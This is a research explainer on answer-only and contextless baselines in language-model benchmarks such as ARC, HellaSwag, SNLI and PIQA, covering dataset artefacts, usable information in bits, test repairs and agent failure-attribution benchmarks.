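The researchers read 50 of LLaMA's correct ARC answers from this procedure. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question. Of those 43 questions, 18 (42%) had the same meaning as the original, though none matched it word for word. When the invented question was answerable but different, a person answering it would have scored 29.3% on the original question, hardly better than guessing. Inferring the question thus accounts for some of the models' success but leaves much of it unexplained.

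### What reasoning models write

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a graduate-level test. Given only the answer options, GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised answer-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, compared with 25 when the models had the question (the paper's introduction gives 27). GPT-5 Mini wrote much longer reasoning traces at higher effort settings, but its answer-only accuracy rose only slightly.

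On Super GPQA, three models scored almost the same with and without the question when they answered without reasoning. When they reasoned, they scored noticeably higher with the question. A small gain from adding the question can therefore mean that a model isn't making much use of it, even if it could.

One researcher classified the strategies in 180 ARC traces written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces and agreed with the first 93% of the time.

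| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | "Need energy to survive" is a universal truth |
| Eliminating an option | Spiders don't eat grass and rabbits don't eat mice |
| Finding a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | It is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

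The paper counts only the last of these as a way to get around the test. On ARC, traces with a shallow cue had about half the odds of ending in the right answer as traces without one. Guessing a question helped only when the guess was right. Among the ARC traces that guessed a question, the guess matched the original in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

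Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a model that guesses the original question will usually answer it correctly, so few failures can contain a matching question. The model may also choose an option first and then construct a question to fit it. In one trace, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model used some science knowledge to identify trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal. It then chose trees because it guessed that a school question was more likely to be about renewable resources.

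### Can the traces be trusted?

Balepur and colleagues checked in three ways whether the traces reflect how the models reach their answers. First, most models gave the same answer with and without reasoning far more often than chance would predict. Second, in more than 90% of cases, GPT-5 correctly identified from a trace which option the model had picked. Third, they altered 42 ARC items, for example by duplicating the correct option or adding a nonsensical one. The three models whose traces they had sorted always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

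A model that picked an answer first and generated a justification afterwards could pass the first two checks. If the answer is usually the same without any reasoning, the reasoning may not be what produced it. The third check is stronger, but the alterations were hard to miss. In one trace, the fact that "an electron" appeared twice was given as a reason it might be the intended answer. A subtler influence, such as the length of an option, might not appear in a trace. The researchers call the traces "soft evidence", which seems right.

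*No Question, No Passage, No Problem*, a 2025 study of reading comprehension, removed the passage and the question. Models still beat the majority baseline on five tests. Two explicit procedures, eliminating options one at a time and inferring a passage that would justify an option, were about as accurate as answering directly. The paper takes this as a sign of "genuine reasoning procedures", but methods that work differently can have the same accuracy.

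### A stricter count of shortcuts

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses question inference to check tests for shortcuts. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the original. In one example, the options include a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. Choosing the can because it is the only drink counts as a shortcut, but choosing it after inferring that the question is about recycling does not.

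On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, this cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The tool's judge, GPT-5, matched human labels on 82% of the validation items. But the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA online, so the models may have recovered some questions from memory, and the true share of shortcuts could be higher than 6%. The rule can also overcount shortcuts, because it includes lucky guesses, and sensible eliminations made without the right question.

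The tool flagged 31% of items in HellaSwag and 34% in GoldenSwag, the version filtered to remove items that models could solve from the endings alone. The three models weren't used in that filtering, so this is some evidence that the filter didn't remove the shortcuts. Removing the flagged items from all 12 tests in the audit left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

### People without the passage or the question

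People can do this too. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, undergraduates scored well above chance on reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, after researchers removed the passages. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better without the passages. The researchers concluded that the SAT reading task largely measures things other than reading comprehension. Freedle and Kostin disputed this conclusion, and the original researchers defended it in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*.

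Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students how they had answered the questions without the passage. The most common strategies, which also worked better than the others, were to choose answers consistent with the other questions and to reconstruct the passage's main theme from the whole set. Reconstructing a text from fragments is arguably a reading skill, which would explain why strong readers do well with or without the passage. It is also close to what large models do when they infer a question from the options, though the students could still see the questions.

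According to Education Week (1994), 350 high school juniors who had not read the passages did worse than 10,000 others who had, by as much as 21 percentage points on some items. Powers and Wilson describe their sample as "verbally able", so the comparison may understate how much the passages help.

WGU Labs' *Test-Taking Savvy Isn't Knowledge* comes closer to an answer-only baseline for people. Twelve technology students answered AI-written questions about nursing or teaching, half of them with the question removed. Overall they got 67.1% right, against 33.3% by chance, and removing the question made little difference. In one item the options were "fixed mindset", "growth mindset" and "reflective practice". The first two are an obvious pair, so the answer is probably one of them. The pilot was small and some students knew a little about the subjects, but if students do about as well without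 the question, the test is a poor measure of nursing knowledge.

Exam designers, like the people who build tests for models, have to watch for questions that can be answered without the passage. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) found that exam candidates could use the same general knowledge that lets a system do this, and proposed metrics for checking questions.

### Is every cue an artefact?

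Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. In a test of language understanding, they argue, no single feature should say anything about the label. If a test has K labels, then for every word

p(label | word) = 1/K

Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually appears in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it may follow "not" or be sarcastic, and so reads the rest. They accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews, but it is a problem when the aim is to measure understanding, because a review's meaning depends on how its words combine.

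They also show why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose "amazing" ought to be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but writers discard a negative example containing it with probability r and start again. For every positive example there are then 1 − r negative ones, so

p(positive | amazing) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If writers discard half of those negative examples, the word is positive two thirds of the time, however large the dataset. A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect. For a word that occurs n times, Gardner and colleagues measure the evidence as

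z = (observed share − 1/K) / √((1/K)(1 − 1/K)/n)

In SNLI, 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions, which gives a z-score of about 12. A word with 10,000 occurrences, only 40% of them in contradictions, would have a z-score of about 14. The test therefore detects common words that are only weakly associated with a label, such as "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral.

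These slight statistical links between single words and labels affect masked models' predictions. Gardner and colleagues gave an ALBERT model trained on SNLI a single word as the premise or the hypothesis and left the other sentence empty. The model's probability for entailment was on average 14.7 points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 most weakly linked. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on the much smaller RTE, it was only 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers note, so these results don't establish how much the words matter in a full sentence.

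In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) reply that removing every such correlation is neither possible nor desirable. After single words are balanced, pairs of words can still correlate with the label. If "very good" and "not bad" are positive in the training data and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, each word is balanced, but a model can memorise the four pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. If the pairs are balanced too, longer combinations can still correlate with the label, and once every combination is balanced there is nothing left to learn.

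Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection is that people rely on defaults. Unless something indicates otherwise, people assume that a question about who the president is refers to the present, that elephants are taller than zebras, and that people are happy to receive gifts. A model that has unlearned these associations is worse at understanding language. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather train models on richer contexts and let them abstain when the context isn't enough. In their example, a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews classified "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence.

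Offering models a way to abstain may not be enough to make them do so. In the 2025 study of reasoning models, adding "I don't know" to the ARC options changed answer-only accuracy by less than five points for all six models tested. However, the prompt included an instruction to use any strategy necessary, which discourages abstaining.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Gardner and colleagues focus mainly on what a test can measure, while Schwartz and Stanovsky focus mainly on what a model should learn from its training data. Someone can consistently want a model to know that elephants are tall and want an inference test to give it no credit for knowing this.

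### An implausible hypothesis and an odd ending

A model that sees only the hypothesis "The zebra is taller than the elephant" will probably guess contradiction. A competent reader would wait for the premise, which might say that an adult zebra is standing over a newborn elephant. In Schwartz and Stanovsky's view, the guess is a sensible default. The single-word rule doesn't exclude it either, because "The elephant is taller than the zebra" has the same words, so a dataset containing both sentences with opposite labels could be perfectly balanced. Only a rule about combinations of words would exclude the guess. A correct guess shouldn't count as inference, because it doesn't depend on the premise, but a commonsense test may be meant to measure this knowledge of animals' usual sizes.

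Now take the HellaSwag ending "is using wrap to wrap a pair of skis". A model may reject it because people seldom write like that. Here both sides should agree that the clumsy wording is an artefact, since it reflects how a language model wrote the ending and nothing about roofs or skis. (Rejecting it because a man on a roof is unlikely to be wrapping skis is another matter, but that requires the context.)

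*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) separates the cases by whether changing a feature would change the correct label. Tidying the ending to "is wrapping a pair of skis" leaves it just as wrong, so a model shouldn't depend on the wording. Swapping the zebra and the elephant can change the label, so the model has to distinguish between them. Adding or removing "not" can change the label too, even though the word also signals contradiction in SNLI. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) describes features like this as necessary but not sufficient for predicting the label, and warns that training a model to ignore them can't be the solution.

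Test writers can try the same kind of edit on a suspicious item. One ARC question asks what best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

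## How to report and read a score against its baselines

Replacing a single option, as with the car engine and the gas stove, can expose a cue in one item. Readers of a published score usually have only the totals, and the simplest way to use them is to subtract the accuracy of the contextless baseline from the accuracy with the full input. The difference is the context gain. The table gives it for Gopher, the largest model that Hoffmann and colleagues tested.

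| Test | Full input | Answer only | Context gain (points) | Room above the baseline (points) | Share of the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1% | 57.0% | 22.1 | 43.0 | 51% |
| WinoGrande | 71.1% | 50.8% | 20.3 | 49.2 | 41% |
| Social IQa | 50.2% | 36.3% | 13.9 | 63.7 | 22% |
| PIQA | 80.5% | 73.2% | 7.3 | 26.8 | 27% |

Gopher has its highest full-input score on PIQA, and also its smallest context gain.

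The last column divides the gain by the most it could have been:

share of the room = (full input − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

Gopher picked the right PIQA solution 73.2% of the time without being given the task, so adding the task could raise its score by at most 26.8 points. Adding the context raised its Social IQa score by nearly twice as many points as its PIQA score, but it could have gained up to 63.7 points there. PIQA therefore ranks last by points gained from context, but third by the share of the possible gain achieved.

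A more common approach is to rescale a score so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compare this with other options for tracking models during training. On this scale, Gopher gets 61% on PIQA and 42% on WinoGrande. If the answer-only score replaces chance as the zero point, Gopher's score drops to 27% on PIQA but only to 41% on WinoGrande.

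The same calculation works for the masked language model scores in earlier sections. Here the baseline comes from a second model trained without the context.

| Model and test | Full input | Without context | Context gain (points) | Share of the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 92.6% | 71.8% | 20.8 | 74% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI (matched) | 90.8% | 62.0% | 28.8 | 76% |
| RoBERTa-large, COPA | 87.7% | 59.6% | 28.1 | 70% |
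| BERT-large, SWAG | 86.7% | 74.8% | 11.9 | 47% |
| BERT-based system, original Story Cloze | 90.1% | 80.6% | 9.5 | 49% |
| BERT-based system, rebuilt Story Cloze | 82.0% | 69.1% | 12.9 | 42% |

The two measures give conflicting results for Story Cloze. On the rebuilt test, the system gained more points from the story but also missed more of the available points. It is best to publish the two raw scores so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

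The share becomes unstable when the baseline is very high. With a baseline of 95%, one extra point of full-input accuracy raises it by 20 percentage points. The share is also measured against a perfect score, which wrong labels and ambiguous items often make impossible. People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag, and using that as the ceiling raises Gopher's share from 51% to 57%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which is about reading information out of a model's internal states, sets similar limits. Its floor is what the partial input determines about the answer, and its ceiling is what the full input determines, which may not be the whole answer.

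### Items gained and items lost

Adding the context can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the subtraction cancels these cases against the improvements. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, write the difference between a model and a restricted-input baseline as

difference = G − L

where G is the share of items that only the model gets right and L is the share that only the baseline gets right. Gopher's 20.3 points on WinoGrande could mean that the context fixed 20.3% of the items and spoiled none. They could also mean that it fixed 49.2% and spoiled 28.9%, since both possibilities fit the published totals. If the answers with and without context were unrelated, the figures would be about 35% and 15%.

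Chizhov and colleagues reported separate shares of HellaSwag items gained (right only with the context) and lost (right only without it). A 1-billion-parameter model from the French company PleIAs gained 13% of items and lost 6%, for a context gain of 7 points. OLMo 2 32B gained 23% and lost 1%, for a context gain of 22 points. A model may guess an item right by luck without the context and then fail it with the context for ordinary reasons, so a lost item doesn't necessarily mean that the context misled the model.

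Context gain also does not measure reasoning, and it can overstate or understate how much a model reasons. In the HellaSwag item about the man on a roof, the correct ending mentions "roofing on a roof", so a model that simply prefers endings that repeat words from the context would gain from seeing the context. A dataset can even be built on which a model gains 66.7 points just by memorising a code. Conversely, a model may reason properly to an answer it would have guessed without the context, in which case the item adds nothing to the gain.

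How researchers score the options also affects the result. With the full input, Hoffmann and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored between 62.5% and 78.7% on PIQA, depending on the scoring formula, the prompt format and which part of the text they scored. That 16.2-point range is more than twice the model's context gain of 7.4 points. The lowest score is below the model's usual answer-only baseline of 70.0%, so comparing the two would give a negative context gain. On WinoGrande the range was only 2.3 points. The researchers varied one kind of choice at a time, so the true ranges may be wider.

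### Measuring in bits

Accuracy treats a model that is 51% sure of the right answer the same as one that is 99% sure. Usable information distinguishes them by measuring, in bits, how much an input reduces a model's uncertainty about the label. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) applied this idea from earlier theoretical work to datasets such as SNLI. The V stands for the family of models making the predictions. Encrypting a text removes none of its information in the classical sense, but BERT can no longer use it, so the usable information for BERT falls.

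To measure it, they fine-tune BERT twice. One copy sees the real inputs and the other sees an empty string for every item, so it can learn only how common each label is. Then, on new items,

usable information = average of [−log₂ P(correct label | empty input)] − average of [−log₂ P(correct label | real input)]

For three equally common labels, the first average is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which is the most information the input could supply. If the input is unrelated to the label, the result is zero no matter how unevenly the labels are distributed, so no separate majority baseline is needed.

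The table shows the results for BERT-base on SNLI, averaged over the three labels, which are almost equally common.

| What BERT sees | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.19 bits |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.11 bits |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 bits |
| Only the words that both sentences share | 0.30 bits |
| Premise only | 0.00 bits |

The hypothesis alone supplies 48% of the bits, but its share looks larger in accuracy. Feng and colleagues' BERT scored 70.1% on hypotheses and 88.3% on full pairs, so the hypothesis-only model reached about two thirds of the full model's margin over chance. The two shares differ because many hypothesis cues only make a label somewhat more likely. Accuracy gives full credit when a guess based on such a cue is right, while the bits also reflect how unsure the model was.

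For a single item, Ethayarajh and colleagues call the quantity pointwise V-information. It is the log probability of the correct label given the input minus its log probability given the empty string. The next table uses two SNLI-style items with invented probabilities. One pairs the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" with the premise about two dogs in a field. The other has the hypothesis about a gentleman "with no chest hair", which is entailed although "no" usually signals contradiction.

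| | Pets on a couch (contradiction) | Gentleman (entailment) |
|---|---|---|
| P(correct label), empty input | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| P(correct label), hypothesis only | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| P(correct label), both sentences | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Bits from the hypothesis | 1.07 | −1.74 |
| Bits added by the premise | 0.44 | 3.00 |
| Total | 1.51 | 1.26 |

In the pets example, the hypothesis raises the probability of contradiction from 1/3 to 0.70, and log₂(0.70 ÷ 1/3) is 1.07 bits. The premise raises it further to 0.95, and log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.70) is 0.44 bits. The premise doesn't improve accuracy on this item, because the hypothesis-only model was already right. In the gentleman example, the hypothesis lowers the probability of the correct label below 1/3, so its contribution is negative. The premise raises that probability again, contributing 3 bits.

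The row for the premise is an example of conditional usable information, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, introduced:

information from X beyond B = uncertainty given B − uncertainty given B and X

Here B is the hypothesis and X is the premise. On SNLI as a whole, the premise adds 1.19 − 0.57, or 0.62 bits. Subtraction works here only because the full input includes the hypothesis. The premise alone provides 0.00 bits, so subtracting the hypothesis's 0.57 bits from that would make the premise look worse than useless, even though it provides a good deal of information about the label once the hypothesis is known.

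Hewitt and colleagues had met this problem in studies of what the layers of a language model represent. Suppose a layer encodes a word's part of speech only when the word's identity doesn't determine it. A classifier trained on that layer alone would do worse than one trained on word identities, because most words are unambiguous, so subtracting the word-identity score from the layer's score would give a negative number. They therefore gave the layer's classifier the word's identity as well. Part-of-speech information in RoBERTa had seemed to fade in the later layers, but with this method they found that the information the layers added beyond the word's identity lasted much deeper into the network.

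Scores in bits also have weaknesses. They depend on the model family. SNLI yields 1.19 bits with BERT-base, while *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.969 with T5-base. They also depend on when training stops. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' runs, usable information was at its lowest after ten passes through the data, although accuracy was only slightly below its peak, because the models gave correct labels lower probability before they began to get them wrong. The 0.62 bits from the premise can't all be credited to inference, since some may come from word overlap, which requires the premise but little understanding of it.

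Zhang and colleagues turn such measurements into pass-or-fail tests for datasets, usually with a tolerance of 0.01 bits. SNLI fails the test that shared words should carry no information about the label, because they carry 0.289 bits. The result can depend heavily on the tolerance, so the number of bits is more informative than the verdict. In a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, a list of offensive words holds 0.563 of the 0.649 usable bits. Because the difference is 0.086 bits, the dataset passes the test that these words should not be enough on their own at a tolerance of 0.01 but fails it at 0.1.

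### Three ways to repair a test

When a contextless baseline is too high, test makers can drop the items that models solve without the context, rewrite the options, or add contexts that make the other option correct.

Dropping items is easy and changes the baseline, as GoldenSwag shows. Chizhov and colleagues first filtered HellaSwag for errors and uneven lengths, which left 2,601 of its 10,042 items. Finally, they removed 1,076 more that at least seven of their ten models could answer without the context.

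Those 1,076 items are 41% of the 2,601, compared with 39% of items that met the same criterion in the original test. Cleaning up the grammar and lengths therefore did not make the endings harder to guess. The filters left in nonsensical wrong endings, which may be the more important cue.

Filtering of this kind can push a baseline below chance, as it did for the smaller models, even if the test has no cues. Suppose that on each item, ten models all pick the same one of the four endings, but their choice is unrelated to the right answer. They are right on 25% of the items by chance. The filter removes those items, so all ten models score 0% on the rest. The models in the study did tend to pick the same endings, since all ten were right on the same 18% of items. If ten models were each right half the time independently, all ten would be right on about 0.1% of items.

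A below-chance baseline shows that the endings contain a cue even without the context, because a classifier could beat chance by avoiding the ending that looks most natural. A below-chance baseline also inflates the context gain, because part of the gain only brings the score back up to chance. Rescaling can hide the problem, since the formula that Qian and colleagues use sets every below-chance score to zero.

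Eight of the ten models had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, so the filter mostly reflects what small models can guess. It always kept items that only the two 32-billion-parameter models could solve from the endings. The filters also raised WikiHow's share of the items from 68% in HellaSwag's validation set to 98% in GoldenSwag, so a change in a model's score may come from the change of subject.

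Rewriting the options avoids some of this because it doesn't discard items, but it removes only the cues that the writers or their filtering model can detect. The baselines for the rebuilt Story Cloze test and for HellaSwag are still well above chance.

Of the three repairs, only balanced pairs, like the bleached and patched shirts, guarantee a particular baseline score. Each option is right in one context and wrong in the other, so a model given only the options scores 50%, regardless of its size or background knowledge. For inference, each hypothesis would need three premises, one for each label, and the hypothesis-only score would be 33.3%.

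This design also stops rewarding models for knowing which event is more common, so it suits a test of inference better than a test of common sense. It takes a lot of work, because people have to write and check the new contexts, and some of these will describe odd situations. It doesn't remove cues that link a context to an option, such as a shared word. Test makers also have to balance the test set, not only the training set. Balanced COPA left the test set unchanged, so an answer-only model could still beat chance on it.

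### Do repaired tests predict anything better?

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared four commonsense tests with their repaired versions, using 23 models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, none of them masked language models. Two of the repaired versions, GoldenSwag and a filtered Social IQa, drop items, while the other two, WinoWhat and a revised PIQA, paraphrase them. They tested whether the repairs change the ranking of the models, and whether the new scores better predict performance on eight other tasks, such as tracking a character's false belief or recognising an indirect request.

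The rankings mostly stayed the same, except on WinoWhat, which predicted the false-belief task less well than WinoGrande did (rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.88). For the other three pairs, Gevers and Daelemans found no reliable evidence that either version predicted the other tasks better.

Neither version predicted performance on other tasks well. Scores correlated clearly with results on the false-belief task and on TRIP, a test of physical plausibility, and less consistently with results on a sarcasm test. On average, a model's rank on a commonsense test differed from its rank on another task by six places, compared with the nearly eight expected if the rankings of the 23 models were unrelated. When the researchers controlled for model size, family and scores on tests of other abilities, no individual correlation remained statistically significant.

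The rankings could have stayed stable even if the cues inflated the scores, because removing a cue that raises every model's score by a similar amount doesn't change the models' order. The models also range from 1 to 72 billion parameters, so differences in general ability probably explain most of the order. A claim such as "this model has 80% of human common sense" depends on the score itself, which a repair can change a great deal, but a claim that one model is better than another may still hold.

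The study also had limited power to detect an improvement. One of the eight tasks has only 31 items, which puts the standard error of a 50% score at 9 points, and several others have between 60 and about 120. The study scored every test by the likelihood of each answer option, so the results may not carry over to models that write out an answer. Still, the finding means that people who show a repaired test has fewer cues need separate evidence that it is better for picking models.

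### Agents and the step that went wrong

Contextless baselines have since spread to tests very different from SNLI. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, often with tools. When it fails, developers want to know which step caused the failure. In several benchmarks, another model, the judge, has to read the log and name that step. Xu and Gao audited three of these benchmarks. Finding the faulty step should require comparing it with other steps. For example, if an agent says it is ready to put a book down, the judge has to look back to see that the agent never found the book.

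A simple word-based classifier, trained to score each step without seeing the rest of the log, found the faulty step in all 311 logs from one agent system. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of them. Each failure in the benchmark came from an error inserted at one step. In 310 of the 311 logs, that was also the last step with any written reasoning from the agent, so choosing the last such step was almost always right.

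As with hypothesis-only classifiers, this result shows that cues exist, but not that judges use them. To test whether they do, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, which moved the cue but left the error in place. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on the task, lost at most 9 points. Four smaller judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels lost between 31 and 99 points, after scoring at least 99.7% on the original logs. Those original scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

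Two systems can get the same score while being right on different cases, as a second benchmark shows. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time were each right on 82 of 163 failures, but each was right on 46 that the other missed. The classifier did better on artificially inserted errors (65.7% against 48.1%), and GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones (54.5% against 20.0%). They tied only because about two thirds of the test consists of inserted errors.

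Some faulty steps may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader could spot it from background knowledge, without the rest of the log. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't separate this effect from the effect of traces left by inserting the mistake.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) use an even simpler baseline, which always names the last step without reading anything. It is right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. They recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best rule of this kind from a method's accuracy and reporting the difference. To avoid choosing a rule that happens to suit the test, they pick it on a random half of the logs, score it on the other half, and average over many splits. The same precaution would help anyone who tries several ways of removing the context and reports the highest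 baseline.

### What to state next to a score

A baseline is hard to interpret unless the report states exactly what input the model received. "Without context" could mean that the researchers deleted the premise, replaced the context with mock Latin or a row of masks, or cut the sentence off before the pronoun. Readers also need to know whether the researchers trained a model on the reduced items or only tested it on them, and whether they calculated the baseline and the full-context score with the same formula. The report should give the share of items with each label, or at least the majority baseline, alongside uniform chance.

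The number of prompts matters because the best score among many is partly luck. Qian and colleagues found that several prompts gave a more useful signal than one, in both small and large models. Averaging over prompts followed the models' progress in training more smoothly, while taking the best prompt separated models from chance more clearly. Some of that separation may be luck, because their chance level doesn't appear to allow for picking the best of several scores. Researchers who report the best prompt for the full input should search equally hard for the best baseline prompt.

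For the sampling error of a context gain, it is not enough to know the two accuracies. Both scores come from the same n items, so the standard error depends on the items gained and lost:

standard error = √((G + L − (G − L)²) / n)

Gopher gains 7.3 points on PIQA's 1,838 items. The standard error of that gain could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6 points, depending on G and L, which aren't published. The gain is clearly above zero either way, but the 7-billion-parameter model's gain of 7.4 points is not evidence that it used the task more than Gopher did.

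The conclusions that each kind of result permits are narrower than the ones people often draw:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained without the context beats the majority baseline | The remaining text predicts the label in this dataset | Whether models that see everything rely on it |
| A model tested, but not trained, without the context beats chance | This model can use the remaining text | Whether it used a flaw in the data or background knowledge |
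| A baseline is at chance | This model found no usable cue in that part of the input | Cues for other models, and cues that need both parts |
| An empty-input score is above uniform chance | The labels are unbalanced, or someone selected the prompt | Anything about inference |
| The context gain is large | The context changes the model's answers for the better | Whether it reasons or matches words |
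| The context gain is small | The score is weak evidence that the model uses the context | Whether it would use the context on harder items |
| A model does well on balanced pairs | The options alone can't explain the score | Cues that link a context to an option |

A full statement of Gopher's PIQA result could read: "Gopher scored 80.5% on 1,838 two-option items. With the task deleted, the same model scored 73.2% on the same items, using the same scoring formula. It was not trained on PIQA. Chance and the majority baseline are both about 50%." The statement would also include the number of prompts tried and the shares of items gained and lost.
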